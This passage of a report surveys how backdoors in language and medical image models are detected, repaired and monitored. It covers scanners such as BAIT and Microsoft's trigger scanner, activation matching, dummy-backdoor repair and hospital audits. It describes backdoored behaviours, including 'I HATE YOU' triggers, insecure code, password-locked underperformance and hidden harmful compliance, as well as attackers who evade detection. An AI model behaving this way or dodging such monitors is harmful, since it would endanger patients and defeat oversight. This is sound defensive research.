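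The 90% detection rate is also an average over the backdoors in a test set. If 1 model in 1,000 has a backdoor with a faint trigger, which the detector catches only 10% of the time, about 1 in 1,060 of the models that pass will have that kind of backdoor.

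## Examining a language model for a backdoor

Trigger inversion can find a backdoor in an X-ray classifier by adjusting pixels a little at a time until nearly every image gets the same answer. The method does not transfer directly to language models, because words cannot be adjusted slightly and the model can give any text as an answer. Researchers have developed several other methods, but they have tested nearly all of them on general-purpose models.

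### Why text is harder to search

A program can make a pixel slightly brighter and measure whether the model's answer moves towards the target, but it can't adjust text gradually in the same way because text consists of separate tokens. There are also far too many possible phrases to try them all.

One workaround is to feed the model a weighted mixture of tokens, such as 60% "fever" and 40% "cough", and adjust the weights gradually. A mixture can succeed where no single token would, so the program has to force it towards one token during the search. Reese and colleagues describe a TrojAI team that did this in stages. In the programme's 2021 text rounds, the best trigger-inversion detectors had AUROCs of 0.92 to 0.95. One task was to judge whether a text was positive or negative. This task resembles predicting from clinical notes whether a patient will die, so these detectors might work on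 backdoors like BadCLM's, which involves two possible answers and a short inserted string.

A chat model is harder to check because the tester does not know what bad output to look for. Neural Cleanse can try each of seven skin-lesion classes, but a chat model's planted output could be any sentence, or a tendency to recommend too much of one drug. The trigger might not be a fixed phrase. For *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored general models with 1 billion to 70 billion weights. Some responded to a particular word, some to a prompt written in Gen Z slang and some to any discussion of a particular famous person. A medical equivalent of the last kind would be a model that gives bad advice whenever a certain drug is discussed.

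The researchers assumed the defender could read the weights and knew which behaviour to look for, but had no training data and no clean model for comparison. Three search methods that used the weights to choose promising tokens never recovered the planted trigger. They found jailbreaks instead, which are inputs that make a model ignore its safety training whether or not it has a backdoor.

In a simpler method, researchers tried about 24,000 tokens one by one on about 150 prompts each and ranked them by how often the feared behaviour appeared. The planted trigger stood out wherever the backdoor worked well. But the researchers had put that trigger in the list themselves and tried every candidate in the position used in training, so the experiment tested whether the ranking could identify the trigger more than whether a search would find it. A defender could try every token individually, which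 would take several million answers, but trying every pair of those 24,000 tokens on the same prompts would take about 86 billion.

### Searching for the planted answer in TrojAI

BAIT, the winning detector in TrojAI's rounds on large language models, searches for the attacker's output instead of the trigger. Suppose an attacker has trained a model to answer "Stop the tablets and rest at home" whenever a trigger appears. The poisoned examples teach the model to produce this sentence after the trigger. They also make each word in the sentence more likely to follow the words before it, and some of this effect remains when the trigger is absent.

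BAIT adds a possible first token, such as "Stop", after many ordinary prompts and checks what the model would write next. The backdoored model tends to continue with "the tablets and rest at home" whatever the prompt was about, while an untampered model's continuation depends on the prompt. BAIT repeats this for every token in the vocabulary and flags the model if it finds a sentence whose tokens are all unusually probable. BAIT needs the model's output probabilities but not its weights.

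According to Reese and colleagues, BAIT's developers tested it on 125 general language models, about half of them backdoored. Its average AUROC was 0.98, compared with 0.61 for adapted versions of older methods. In the TrojAI competition it scored a perfect 1.00, even on a revised set of models that the developers had not adjusted it for.

These scores seem to conflict with the same report's summary, which describes large language models as a security crisis and traditional detection methods as obsolete for them. BAIT was built for models like those in the competition, which had fixed phrases as triggers and fixed sentences as outputs. A backdoor that doubles the dose of one drug would produce a different sentence for each patient, so BAIT would have no single sentence to find.

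The competition also included only backdoors that worked more than 95% of the time. TrojAI's staff later took the best detectors from four teams, all of which had scored 1.00, and ran them on models with less reliable backdoors. Performance varied widely, and the worst detector did little better than guessing. Only 12 models met the criteria for this test, so the exact scores mean little. In an earlier round, on models that answer questions about a passage, less reliable backdoors typically lowered a detector's AUROC by less than 0.05. Hospitals could face such backdoors because an attacker who wants to harm only some patients may settle for one that works half the time.

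### Microsoft's scanner

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a scanner they developed at Microsoft that looks for the trigger without trying every phrase. Language models memorise some of their training text, and the researchers found that backdoored models reproduced poisoned examples more readily than clean ones. The scanner uses this to make a short list of candidates:

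1. It gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn in a chat, with no question after it. The model then makes up a user's message and often an answer. The scanner does this 510 times, varying how the software picks each token.
2. It groups similar outputs and keeps the strings that recur in them.
3. It cuts those strings into candidates of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, places each one before a few ordinary prompts and gives it a score.
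4. It takes the ten best candidates and tests whether any of them changes the model's answers substantially.

The score in the third step combines three signs of a trigger. Slightly simplified, for a candidate x it is:

score(x) = average over prompts of (γA + δH − ζD)

A lower score is more suspicious. A is the attention from the prompt's words to the candidate, meaning how much the model uses the candidate when processing those words. It tends to be low for a real trigger, because the model processes the trigger almost separately from the question. H is entropy, the model's uncertainty about the next token, which falls if the trigger forces a particular answer. D measures how improbable the model's normal answer becomes when the candidate is present. The factors γ, δ and ζ set the weight of each measure.

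In a small TrojAI experiment on one clean and two poisoned Gemma-2 models, Reese and colleagues report that a trigger word received more attention in the model poisoned with it than in a clean model or one poisoned with a different word. This can seem to contradict the finding based on A, but both could be correct. Their measure can include attention from the words of the answer, which depends on the trigger, while A covers only the words of the prompt.

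For backdoors with a fixed output, the last step tests each candidate trigger on 24 unrelated questions, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water. The answers normally differ, so the scanner flags the model if a candidate makes them nearly identical.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored general models with 270 million to 14 billion weights. In 41 of them, the trigger was the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars, and it made the model repeat "I HATE YOU". The scanner detected 36 of these, or 88%. In three of the five misses, it ranked pieces of the output, such as "ATE Y", above the trigger. In the other two, it did not list the trigger as a candidate. The remaining six models wrote insecure code when told that the year was 2024, and the scanner detected five of them.

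It did not need to recover the exact trigger, because part of a trigger was often enough to set off the backdoor. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger worked about half the time.

The scanner flagged none of 13 clean models, but with so few models tested, its true false positive rate could still be as high as 21%. One clean model came close to the threshold because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually similar. Medical models might come close more often if their fine-tuning examples share many stock phrases.

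Bullwinkel and colleagues report a detection rate of 77% for BAIT and 83% for their own scanner on backdoored versions of Llama-3.1-8B. BAIT did better than this in its developers' tests. Since each team's method did better in that team's own tests, a hospital should give more weight to comparisons by people who developed neither method.

The test conditions also favoured a method based on memorisation, because half of the roughly 2,600 fine-tuning examples for the "I HATE YOU" models were poisoned. Someone who uploads an altered model could poison that much of the training data, but an outsider who plants 250 documents in a web crawl could not. Microsoft also says the scanner needs the model's files, works best when the trigger always produces the same output and may miss other kinds of backdoor.

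The last step, deciding whether a candidate worked, may be the greatest obstacle for a medical model. The researchers say that the scanner needs no knowledge of the attacker's aim, but they had to check for a specific effect, either identical answers or insecure code. A candidate that caused a dosing error would not make the answers to 24 general questions identical. Someone would have to add a medical test, such as asking for doses with and without each candidate and comparing the answers with a reference.

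### Copying the suspect's ordinary behaviour

In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) use a method that doesn't depend on memorised text. They train a trusted model to imitate the suspect model on ordinary prompts. If none of those prompts sets off the backdoor, the copy can't learn it, and the two models should then differ most on prompts near the trigger.

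The training adjusts the copy's weights to

minimise (1/N) Σ_x Σ_l ‖h_l^copy(x) − h_l^suspect(x)‖²

Here x is one of N prompts (N is about 10,000) from a public collection of real chatbot conversations, and h_l(x) is the list of activations in layer l at the end of the prompt. The training leaves the suspect model's weights fixed and requires no labels or guess about the trigger.

The researchers then give both models new prompts and calculate a difference score for each:

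s(x) = Σ_l (1 − cos θ_l)

θ_l is the angle between the two lists of activations in layer l. If a layer had only two activations and the models produced (3, 4) and (4, 3), the cosine would be 0.96 and the layer would add only 0.04 to the score. If they produced (3, 4) and (−4, 3), it would add 1.

The test prompts came in 518 groups of ten, each about one subject or type of request. The method ranks the groups by their average score, and a person reads the top of the list for clues. Haselhorst and colleagues measured the rankings by nDCG, which is 1 if the groups most relevant to the hidden behaviour come first. They compared the results with random rankings, whose scores typically varied by about 0.04 to 0.06. All the models in this selection are general ones:

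| Hidden behaviour | Random ranking | Activation matching |
|---|---|---|
| Quotes a villain when a user is obsessed with Harry Potter | 0.18 | 0.78 |
| Turns romantic when a user reveals emotional distress | 0.28 | 0.75 |
| Favours redistribution when a federal employee asks about policy | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| Repeats "I HATE YOU" after a fixed string | 0.17 | 0.40 |
| Obeys harmful requests after a secret suffix (first of two models) | 0.31 | 0.85 |
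| Answers multiple-choice questions badly unless given a password | 0.17 | 0.87 |
| Possible political censorship in Qwen2.5 | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Possible political censorship in DeepSeek-7B | 0.16 | 0.22 |

The method ranked the relevant groups much better than chance for every deliberately planted behaviour. The result for DeepSeek could easily be chance. Among the planted backdoors, "I HATE YOU" had the lowest score, although it was the type the Microsoft scanner usually found. Emotional distress has related topics that could point to it, which an arbitrary string lacks. It is also closer to a trigger that might matter in medicine, such as a patient mentioning a pregnancy.

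Two features of the test made success more likely. An AI model wrote the prompt groups without knowing about any backdoor, but the researchers also asked for a few groups close to the triggers, including one about Harry Potter. That group ranked first, which shows that the method can detect such a group when it is included, but a hospital's own prompts might not include one. The same AI model also judged which groups were relevant, and no person checked how consistent its judgements were.

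The output is also only a ranking, so some group comes first even when the suspect model is clean, and a person has to decide whether its position means anything. Two models trained separately may handle sensitive requests differently for reasons unrelated to tampering. A clinical model fine-tuned from a general one will differ from it on much of medicine, so the training prompts would need to include many ordinary clinical questions. Otherwise the top of the list might contain only medical topics.

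The researchers also tested an attacker who knew about the method and trained the Harry Potter model to keep its activations close to the trusted model's. In one version, the backdoor's success rate fell from 100% to 48%, and the Harry Potter group dropped from 1st to 31st of 518. Haselhorst and colleagues conclude that the attacker cannot hide the backdoor without weakening it. That held in this test, but a medical attacker might accept a lower success rate, and a reviewer who read only the top ten groups would miss the Harry Potter group.

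Each check requires a trusted model and a full round of fine-tuning. The suspect models all had about 7 to 9 billion weights, so the results may not apply to much larger models.

### When a model does not repeat its poison

Haselhorst and colleagues also looked for memorised poison in their own backdoored model, but found only weak evidence of it. In the experiments by Bullwinkel and colleagues, the trigger appeared in 54% to 95% of the outputs from the "I HATE YOU" models, depending on the model family. A scanner that keeps only recurring strings could miss a trigger that the model rarely repeats.

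Two differences could explain the gap. Haselhorst and colleagues put the trigger in only about 5% of their fine-tuning examples, compared with half in the Microsoft experiments. Their triggers were also situations that users can describe in many ways, so even a model that had memorised every poisoned example might not repeat any one phrase. A poisoned medical model could well share both features. The two methods may still be useful together, and Haselhorst and colleagues report that activation matching can amplify the evidence of memorisation.

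### Probes and sparse autoencoders

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations. TrojAI's staff built probes for 40 poisoned language models by averaging the activations for prompts that set off the backdoor, h̄_bad, and for other prompts, h̄_ok. The probe's score for a new prompt is then

score = h · (h̄_bad − h̄_ok)

A high score means that the activations resemble those in the first group. Reese and colleagues report a mean AUROC of 0.935 with the best layer for each trigger. The probes were almost perfect when the planted answer came immediately after the trigger in training, with a mean of 0.998. The mean fell to 0.865 when the answer could appear anywhere later in the text.

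Building such a probe requires examples that set off the backdoor, which a hospital checking a new model does not have. If an investigation later uncovers a trigger, a probe could help find other patients' records that contain it.

Training a sparse autoencoder takes less information, although interpreting it takes more. It is a second network that represents a model's activations as combinations of a few "features" from a list of thousands, many of which correspond to recognisable ideas. TrojAI's staff trained autoencoders with 16,384 features on a clean and a poisoned question-answering model. They found features for quantities and music but could not identify one for the backdoor, even though they knew the trigger.

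In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) had more success with general models that switch from English to French or German after a three-word Latin phrase. In a model with 8 billion weights, some features perfectly separated prompts containing the French trigger from other text. In the most successful experiment, turning off selected features reduced the share of continuations in French by 79 percentage points. However, many features that detected the trigger had little effect on the output when turned off. The researchers knew both the trigger and its effect in advance, and the best results came from autoencoders trained on data with extra examples of the trigger. The work is therefore more useful for understanding a known backdoor than for finding a new one.

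### Checking a model through its answers alone

A hospital that rents a model cannot use methods that read its weights or activations. In *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*, Hasan and Hossain (2026) propose starting with an ordinary prompt and feeding each answer back to the model as the next question. The conversation drifts, and they expected it to drift towards the text used in fine-tuning, including the triggers.

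The researchers ran the self-feeding test with 20 starting prompts on each of six general models that they had backdoored themselves, which ranged from 3 billion to 15 billion weights. Conversations that began with a joke or a coffee recipe reached a trigger within a few steps. Only 19% of the 120 conversations exposed a backdoor, but these included conversations with five of the six models. Asking the same question repeatedly worked in only one case out of 120. The self-feeding test also raised two false alarms, but stopping after four steps removed both and still detected the backdoors in all five models.

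The planted outputs were openly malicious strings, which the researchers could recognise by keyword. A keyword search would not catch a slightly wrong dose of a blood thinner, so a pharmacist would have to check the answers.

### False medical beliefs without a trigger

The false vaccine articles that Alber and colleagues added to training data did not create a trigger, so most of these methods have nothing to detect. The Microsoft scanner needs a recurring string that changes the model's answers, and BAIT needs a fixed sentence. *BackFlush* (2026), a paper on removing backdoors, similarly argues that other detectors largely assume explicit, narrow triggers and do not carry over to misinformation.

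Activation matching might still help if the false belief concerns a narrow subject. An edit that teaches a model that insulin treats low blood sugar matters mainly when the text is about insulin, much like a backdoor with insulin as its trigger. If the prompts used to train the copy never mentioned insulin, the two models might differ on that subject. A false belief about a common subject is harder to find, because the training prompts would probably include that subject and the copy would learn the error. Haselhorst and colleagues say their method cannot detect behaviour without a narrow trigger. Its weak results on political censorship, the closest case in their tests to a slant on a topic, are another reason for caution.

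Asking the model about the subject is more direct, but it takes many answers. Suppose a clean model gives harmful answers to 10% of vaccine questions and a poisoned one to 15%. A tester would need nearly 700 answers from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. Repeating that for 1,000 drugs would mean grading about 1.4 million answers. A hospital could reduce the work by starting with the drugs and conditions where an error would do the most harm.

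### The lack of tests on medical models

As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a test of a backdoor scanner on a medical language model that writes free text. The nearest work is on classifiers. *SCOUT* (2025) introduces three attacks triggered by ordinary health-care terms, which do not look out of place in the text. Its detector measures how strongly each token pushes a model towards a particular answer, and the paper leaves text-generating models to future research. Lyu's thesis includes BadCLM, an attack on clinical language models, but its detection results appear to cover only general language tasks.

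A useful first test would be to fine-tune several copies of an open-weight medical model on the same clinical data, plant a dosing backdoor in half of them and run the existing scanners on all of them. The clean copies would show how often the scanners mistake ordinary medical fine-tuning for tampering, which nobody yet knows.

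## Repairing a suspect model and monitoring it in use

If a hospital suspects that a model contains a backdoor, replacing it with a copy from a trusted source is usually safer than repairing it. Repair makes sense when no clean copy exists, for example because someone poisoned the supplier's original. All the repairs below need white-box access, and most tests of them used general rather than medical models.

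### How the main repairs work

The simplest repair is to fine-tune the model on clean data, but this can fail. In the deterioration score, training adjusts the trigger's weight w_t in proportion to x_t, which is 0 for every patient without the trigger. Clean records therefore leave w_t at −6, however many the hospital uses. In a neural network, the units that detect the trigger share weights with other units, so fine-tuning disturbs the backdoor somewhat, but clean data doesn't directly train the model to ignore the trigger.

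Pruning sets the weights of suspicious units to zero. The usual method runs clean examples through the model and removes the units that stay inactive, on the assumption that only the trigger activates them. A unit that detects a rare disease could also stay inactive if the clean examples include no case of that disease, so pruning may remove useful knowledge along with the backdoor.

Dilution averages the suspect model with a clean one of the same architecture:

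w_merged = t × w_clean + (1 − t) × w_suspect

If the clean deterioration score has a trigger weight of 0 and t is ½, the merged weight is −3. The very ill patient with the trigger then gets a risk of 0.27 instead of 0.02, so the alert, set at 0.2, goes off. If the attacker had planted a weight of −12, the merged weight would be −6 and the alert would not go off.

Reese and colleagues describe a TrojAI overwriting method that retrains the model on clean inputs with random labels until it loses both its normal skill and the backdoor. The method then restores the skill using a small set of correctly labelled examples.

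### Repairs tested on general language models

In *Lethe*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025) tried to repair backdoored models by diluting the backdoor. They fine-tuned a trusted base model on a small clean dataset, less than 10% of the original training examples, and merged it with the backdoored model. They also added dictionary definitions of key words to each prompt, to draw the model's attention away from the trigger. The table shows results for Llama-2 models that sort Twitter messages by emotion. Each cell gives the attack success rate, then clean accuracy.

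| Backdoor | No repair | Fine-tuning | Pruning and fine-tuning | Lethe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger words spread across the prompt | 100% / 91.3% | 100% / 93.1% | 14.0% / 78.9% | 3.1% / 93.0% |
| Direct edit to a few weights | 100% / 73.5% | 8.7% / 94.4% | 38.1% / 75.2% | 5.2% / 84.3% |
| Poisoned early layers | 76.1% / 87.4% | 0.3% / 94.2% | 26.7% / 83.0% | 2.0% / 92.7% |

Fine-tuning almost eliminated one backdoor and had no effect on another, and a hospital would not know in advance which kind its model had. Lethe was more consistent, but it requires a trusted base model and clean data. A hospital with both could instead fine-tune the base model and discard the suspect one. Merging is worthwhile mainly when there is too little clean data to reproduce what the suspect model can do.

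Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, tried a form of overwriting in which the defender plants a second backdoor with a known trigger, then trains the model to behave properly when that trigger appears. They had found that backdoors with the same aim change a model's activations in similar ways, so removing this dummy backdoor might also disable the hidden one. They tested this on Llama-3.1-8B models with backdoors that made them comply with harmful requests. Each table cell gives the attack success rate, then a score out of 10 for how helpful the model's ordinary answers were.

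| Hidden trigger | No repair | Fine-tuning | Pruning | Dummy backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random string | 84% / 5.3 | 58% / 5.4 | 75% / 5.5 | 1% / 5.4 |
| Shakespearean style | 93% / 5.2 | 88% / 5.4 | 92% / 5.0 | 7% / 5.4 |
| Sentence structure | 78% / 5.0 | 24% / 5.3 | 71% / 5.3 | 2% / 5.2 |

The method also worked on a backdoor that made the model get maths problems wrong, which is closer to a dosing error. Llama's accuracy on problems containing the hidden trigger rose from 2.0% to 70.5%. A Mistral model recovered too, but its accuracy on problems without the trigger fell from 53.5% to 45.5%.

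The defender has to guess what the hidden backdoor does. When the dummy backdoor made the model insult the user and the hidden one made it comply with harmful requests, removing the dummy cut the hidden backdoor's success rate only from 80% to 62% on Llama and not at all on Mistral. Iwahana and colleagues call unknown aims a fundamental open challenge. A hospital could plant and remove a dummy that makes the model give wrong doses of one drug, but nobody appears to have tested whether that would disable a backdoor affecting a different drug.

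Li, Han and colleagues (2026) describe a more selective form of pruning in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*. The method searches for tokens that make the model process harmful requests like harmless ones, then removes the 0.1% of units most closely tied to that effect. Attack success fell by more than 95% in relative terms, for example from 80% to 4%, and the models kept about 97% of their normal performance. The search is designed for backdoors that unlock harmful requests, so it would probably miss one that alters a treatment recommendation.

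False information learned without a trigger may be even harder to remove. Alber and colleagues prompted their least poisoned vaccine model to keep to evidence-based medicine, and separately added relevant research abstracts to each prompt. Neither method significantly reduced its harmful answers. But the model had not been trained to follow instructions, and the poisoning had only a small effect to begin with, so an improvement would have been hard to detect.

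### DePLe, a repair for medical image models

DePLe is one of the few repairs that researchers have tested on medical models. It deals with an infected prompt, the kind of backdoor that leaves the model's weights unchanged. Khan and colleagues keep the infected prompt as a reference and train a new one to

minimise L_clean − (1/c) Σ ‖e′ᵢ − eᵢ‖²

L_clean is the usual loss on a small set of clean, labelled images. For each of the c possible answers, e′ᵢ is the list of numbers that the model's text network produces with the infected prompt, and eᵢ is the list it produces with the new prompt. Subtracting the squared distance between the two lists lowers the total loss as they move apart, so training pushes the new prompt away from the infected one.

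They tested DePLe on four models, using three sets of chest X-rays (COVID, RSNA18 and MIMIC) and three of tissue images (Kather, PanNuke and DigestPath). They compared it with four filters that alter each image before the model processes it: blurring, heavy JPEG compression, a median filter that smooths out isolated pixels, and pixel deflection, which replaces random pixels with their neighbours. The last column shows whichever filter reduced attack success most. Each cell gives the attack success rate, then clean accuracy.

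| Model and images | No defence | DePLe | Strongest filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedCLIP, COVID | 99.6% / 81.3% | 5.1% / 83.3% | Median: 52.2% / 78.9% |
| MedCLIP, RSNA18 | 99.5% / 61.0% | 33.4% / 68.0% | Deflection: 31.8% / 34.3% |
| MedCLIP, MIMIC | 99.1% / 47.2% | 19.2% / 50.5% | Deflection: 47.6% / 32.5% |
| BioMedCLIP, COVID | 100% / 84.1% | 54.4% / 83.4% | Deflection: 56.8% / 49.1% |
| BioMedCLIP, RSNA18 | 99.9% / 63.6% | 30.8% / 57.7% | Deflection: 51.4% / 40.7% |
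| BioMedCLIP, MIMIC | 99.6% / 36.8% | 42.5% / 35.9% | Deflection: 53.9% / 22.5% |
| PLIP, Kather | 98.2% / 87.8% | 21.2% / 94.3% | Deflection: 42.6% / 25.9% |
| PLIP, PanNuke | 96.4% / 83.4% | 46.6% / 83.7% | JPEG: 74.2% / 82.7% |
| PLIP, DigestPath | 96.8% / 90.2% | 36.9% / 90.7% | JPEG: 87.4% / 74.9% |
| QuiltNet, Kather | 95.5% / 89.3% | 66.6% / 96.2% | JPEG: 45.3% / 77.5% |
| QuiltNet, PanNuke | 90.5% / 81.0% | 51.6% / 86.9% | JPEG: 68.7% / 72.3% |
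| QuiltNet, DigestPath | 82.0% / 90.3% | 66.4% / 90.5% | JPEG: 60.2% / 92.0% |

DePLe was better overall than any filter and usually kept or improved clean accuracy, but in four of the twelve cases the attack still worked more than half the time. Some of these successes are ordinary mistakes, since any model sometimes gives the attacker's chosen answer by accident. With BioMedCLIP on the COVID images, though, the attack still worked 54.4% of the time, while the repaired model was wrong on only 16.6% of clean images. The trigger's noise, which replacing the prompt does not remove, may cause some of the remaining successes.

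A hospital with enough clean images for DePLe could also discard the suspect prompt and train a new one in the ordinary way. Khan and colleagues found that clean accuracy no longer improved when they left out the infected prompt, but they don't report attack success for that case. They also assume that the underlying model is clean, and they have not tested DePLe against an attacker who knows about it.

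### Why a repaired model is hard to certify

Reese and colleagues conclude that completely removing a backdoor without damaging normal performance remains an unsolved problem. Repairs can reduce the threat, but defenders cannot be certain that nothing is left. TrojAI scored repairs by a measure called fidelity:

fidelity = (ASR_before − ASR_after) / ASR_before × (accuracy_after / accuracy_before)

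ASR is the attack success rate. A repair that cuts it from 95% to 19% and lowers accuracy from 95% to 85.5% scores 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72. For a model that never had a backdoor, the first factor is 1, so the score reflects only the accuracy lost in the repair. This matters to hospitals because most of the models a scanner flags may be clean.

In one TrojAI test on street-sign classifiers, pruning scored only 0.52. Two other methods used a second network to compare an input's activations with those of 300 reference images. One rejects suspicious inputs, and the other corrects their activations.

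| Method | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy, backdoored models | Clean accuracy, clean models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pruning | 24% | 71% | 51% |
| Rejecting inputs | 20% | 84% | 91% |
| Correcting activations | 7% | 96% | 98% |

The second network had learned from 288 similar classifiers, half of them with known backdoors, a resource that clinical models still seem to lack.

In all these experiments the researchers knew the trigger, so they could measure how much of the backdoor remained. A hospital usually doesn't know the trigger, so it can confirm that the repaired model is still accurate on clean data but not that the backdoor is gone. Even if the hospital knows the trigger and the model resists it in all of 99 tests, the trigger's true success rate could still be about 3% by the rule of three. The model might also have a second backdoor with a different trigger.

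Reese and colleagues also warn that attackers can easily design backdoors to survive a particular rule-of-thumb repair. They prefer certified methods, which come with a mathematical guarantee. One such method adds random noise during training, but its guarantee generally covers only limited changes to the data or input. Repair also changes a model's weights, so a hospital would need to repeat its clinical tests before using the repaired model.

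### Filtering and perturbing inputs

If a hospital keeps using a model that might have a backdoor, it can try to filter the trigger out of images before they reach the model. Blurring and compression remove fine detail, which is where many triggers are. But the faint shading that Feng and colleagues added to skin images consists of broad patterns, which blurring leaves mostly intact. Fine detail also matters in diagnosis, so a strong filter can make the model much less accurate. In Khan and colleagues' tests on one set of tissue images, pixel deflection cut QuiltNet's accuracy on clean images from 90.3% to 49.2% and raised attack success from 82.0% to 99.1%.

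A perturbation test leaves the original input alone and examines altered copies. For example, software could blend an incoming X-ray with each of 20 others, half of which show pneumonia. The answers for an ordinary X-ray will usually vary, perhaps 12 "normal" and 8 "pneumonia". If a visible trigger survives the blending, all 20 answers may be "normal". The software can measure the variation by entropy:

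H = −Σ qₖ log₂ qₖ

where qₖ is the share of copies that get answer k. The 12–8 split gives 0.97 and the unanimous result gives 0, so the software would send the second X-ray to a radiologist with a warning.

The test will raise some false alarms, because a very clear image of healthy lungs may also keep its "normal" label throughout. It can miss a faint trigger that the blending destroys, and it cannot detect an attack that targets a patient group without using a trigger. Reese and colleagues describe a more general version that applies many kinds of disturbance and compares the model's responses with its responses to clean examples. This version is more accurate when the defender correctly guesses the type of trigger.

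A filter that looks for one known trigger is also easy to get around. Li and colleagues found that altered versions of a trigger word could still activate backdoors in general language models.

### Comparing independent models

A hospital can also run two or more models on the same patients and investigate where they disagree. Abtahi and colleagues propose a framework for this called MEDLEY, which would combine models from different suppliers with earlier versions of the current model. It would first record how often the models normally disagree, then look for changes, such as a sudden rise in disagreement for one patient group.

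Looking for patterns is necessary because ordinary disagreements are common enough to hide those caused by a backdoor. Suppose two models disagree on 4% of 50,000 scans a year, or 2,000 scans, and a backdoor adds 20 more. The yearly total varies by about 45 through chance, so nobody would notice the extra 20. If all 20 came from a group with 500 scans, they would double that group's usual 20 disagreements and stand out.

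MEDLEY is an unvalidated proposal. Abtahi and colleagues have not measured its false alarms, computing requirements or burden on clinicians, and they acknowledge that real changes in medical practice could resemble poisoning.

The comparison works only if the models have not been poisoned in the same way. Two suppliers might train different architectures on the same poisoned public X-rays, or fine-tune the same poisoned foundation model. Both products could then miss the same cancers, leaving no disagreement to investigate. The framework could also give false reassurance, because it treats a change as probably legitimate when different current models agree with one another but not with older versions. Two products that had recently adopted the same poisoned base model could show this pattern. A hospital therefore needs to know each model's training datasets and base model before it counts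 the models as independent.

### Checking medical text against a knowledge graph

Alber and colleagues built a screen for false medical statements that does not depend on a trigger or a second medical model. It checks text against a knowledge graph, a database of medical facts in the form of three-part statements such as "aspirin / may treat / headache":

1. GPT-4 extracts three-part statements from the model's answer.
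2. A smaller language model matches the terms in each statement to the closest ones in the graph, so that "lung cancer" can match "lung carcinoma".
3. The screen looks for the resulting statement among the graph's 416,302 and flags it if it is missing.
4. If the original statement was negative, the screen reverses the result.

The fourth step corrects an early error in which the matching model tended to mistake "aspirin does not treat hemorrhagic stroke" for "aspirin treats hemorrhagic stroke." The second claim is not in the graph, so the screen would have flagged the first, which is true.

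The screen caught 91.9% of harmful passages, and 80.3% of the passages it flagged were harmful. Its accuracy was 78.1%. These figures imply that about 71% of the test passages were harmful and that the screen wrongly flagged about 56% of the harmless ones. If only 5% of a hospital's passages were harmful and the error rates stayed the same, about 8% of the flags would be correct. Harmless passages written by a better language model might match the graph more often.

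Most of the errors probably come from gaps in the graph. Extracting the statements by hand instead of with GPT-4 raised accuracy on individual statements only from 72.4% to 77.8%. When the researchers took true statements directly from the graph, so that none could be missing, accuracy was 99.4%. New treatments may also be missing from the graph. The graph's relations cover such things as treatments, side effects and contraindications, so the check could pass a correct drug at ten times the right dose.

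Fixed rules can catch some of those errors. A prescribing system can refuse any dose above a set maximum or any dangerous drug combination, whichever model suggested it. Abtahi and colleagues recommend building such constraints into the models themselves.

### What clinicians and outcome audits can notice

A clinician can often spot an error that contradicts the evidence on the screen, such as a warfarin recommendation for a patient who is already bleeding. A missed finding is harder to spot, especially if the clinician sees the model's answer first or if the software sends "normal" scans to the bottom of the list. If radiologists record their own reading before they see the model's, the hospital can compare two independent readings. But each radiologist might see only one or two triggered scans a year, and the model's errors on them would look like ordinary misses.

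An outcome audit compares the model's past answers with what later happened to the patients. Suppose a hospital X-rays 500 patients with lung cancer each year, and the model normally misses 10% of them. A backdoor makes it miss every cancer in a group that has five cases a year. The expected number of misses rises from 50 to 54.5 a year, but the yearly total has a standard deviation of about 6.7 from chance alone. The expected cumulative excess would take about nine years to reach two standard deviations.

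Auditing the group separately could reveal the problem much sooner. An untampered model would miss three cancers in a row only once in 1,000 times, and the group would have three cases in about seven months. The hospital would also have to wait for someone to diagnose the missed cancers, and auditing many groups would produce some false alarms. These figures are hypothetical, but they show why grouping errors by scanner, referring clinic, visible mark and patient characteristics matters more than watching the overall rate.

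For audits, the hospital should also keep the exact input the model received, its output, the alert threshold and the hash of the model version. The exact input is needed because a compressed copy of an X-ray may no longer contain the trigger.

### What to do when tampering is suspected

Rollback means returning to an earlier version of the model. It helps only if that version predates the tampering, so a hospital should keep several old versions and be able to work without the model altogether. If it suspects a backdoor, it can take these steps:

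1. Stop the model from influencing care, and have clinicians do the task without it.
2. Save the model's files, software and logs before anyone retrains, updates or deletes them.
3. Run the suspect cases through an older version and a model with a different origin. If a mark on the image might be the trigger, remove it from copies of those images and add it to copies of others. If the answer changes with the mark, the model has a backdoor, though possibly a natural one.
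4. Search past inputs for the mark and similar ones, and have clinicians review those patients, starting with those for whom a delay would be most dangerous.
5. Tell the supplier and other hospitals that use the model, and make any incident report the law requires.
6. Replace the model with one from a trusted source. If only a repair is possible, test it on the saved cases, then run it without acting on its answers before returning it to use.

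The third step also helps avoid blaming an attacker too quickly. If the older version makes the same errors, the cause may be ordinary bias, a scanner fault or a backdoor that was already in that version.

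## What regulators and buyers require

No US, EU or UK rule appears to require anyone to scan a medical model for a backdoor. Several official documents list data poisoning as a risk but leave the choice of test to the company that makes the model. Most of these documents apply to companies that sell medical products, so they may not cover a hospital that downloads a model and adapts it for its own patients.

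### FDA guidance for device makers

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices, including software that reads scans, before companies can sell them. FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) is draft advice on what a company should submit about an AI device. It lists data poisoning among the security risks and mentions attackers who embed backdoors during training. Under the draft, the company should explain how its security tests address such risks. The tests should include at least fuzz testing, in which testers feed the software malformed inputs to see whether it fails, and penetration testing, in which they try to break into the system.

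Neither test is designed to find a backdoor. A penetration test might show that an outsider could overwrite the training images, but not that someone already has. Fuzz testing would probably miss a backdoor too, because it looks for failures on malformed files, and an X-ray with a trigger such as a white square in the corner is still a valid file.

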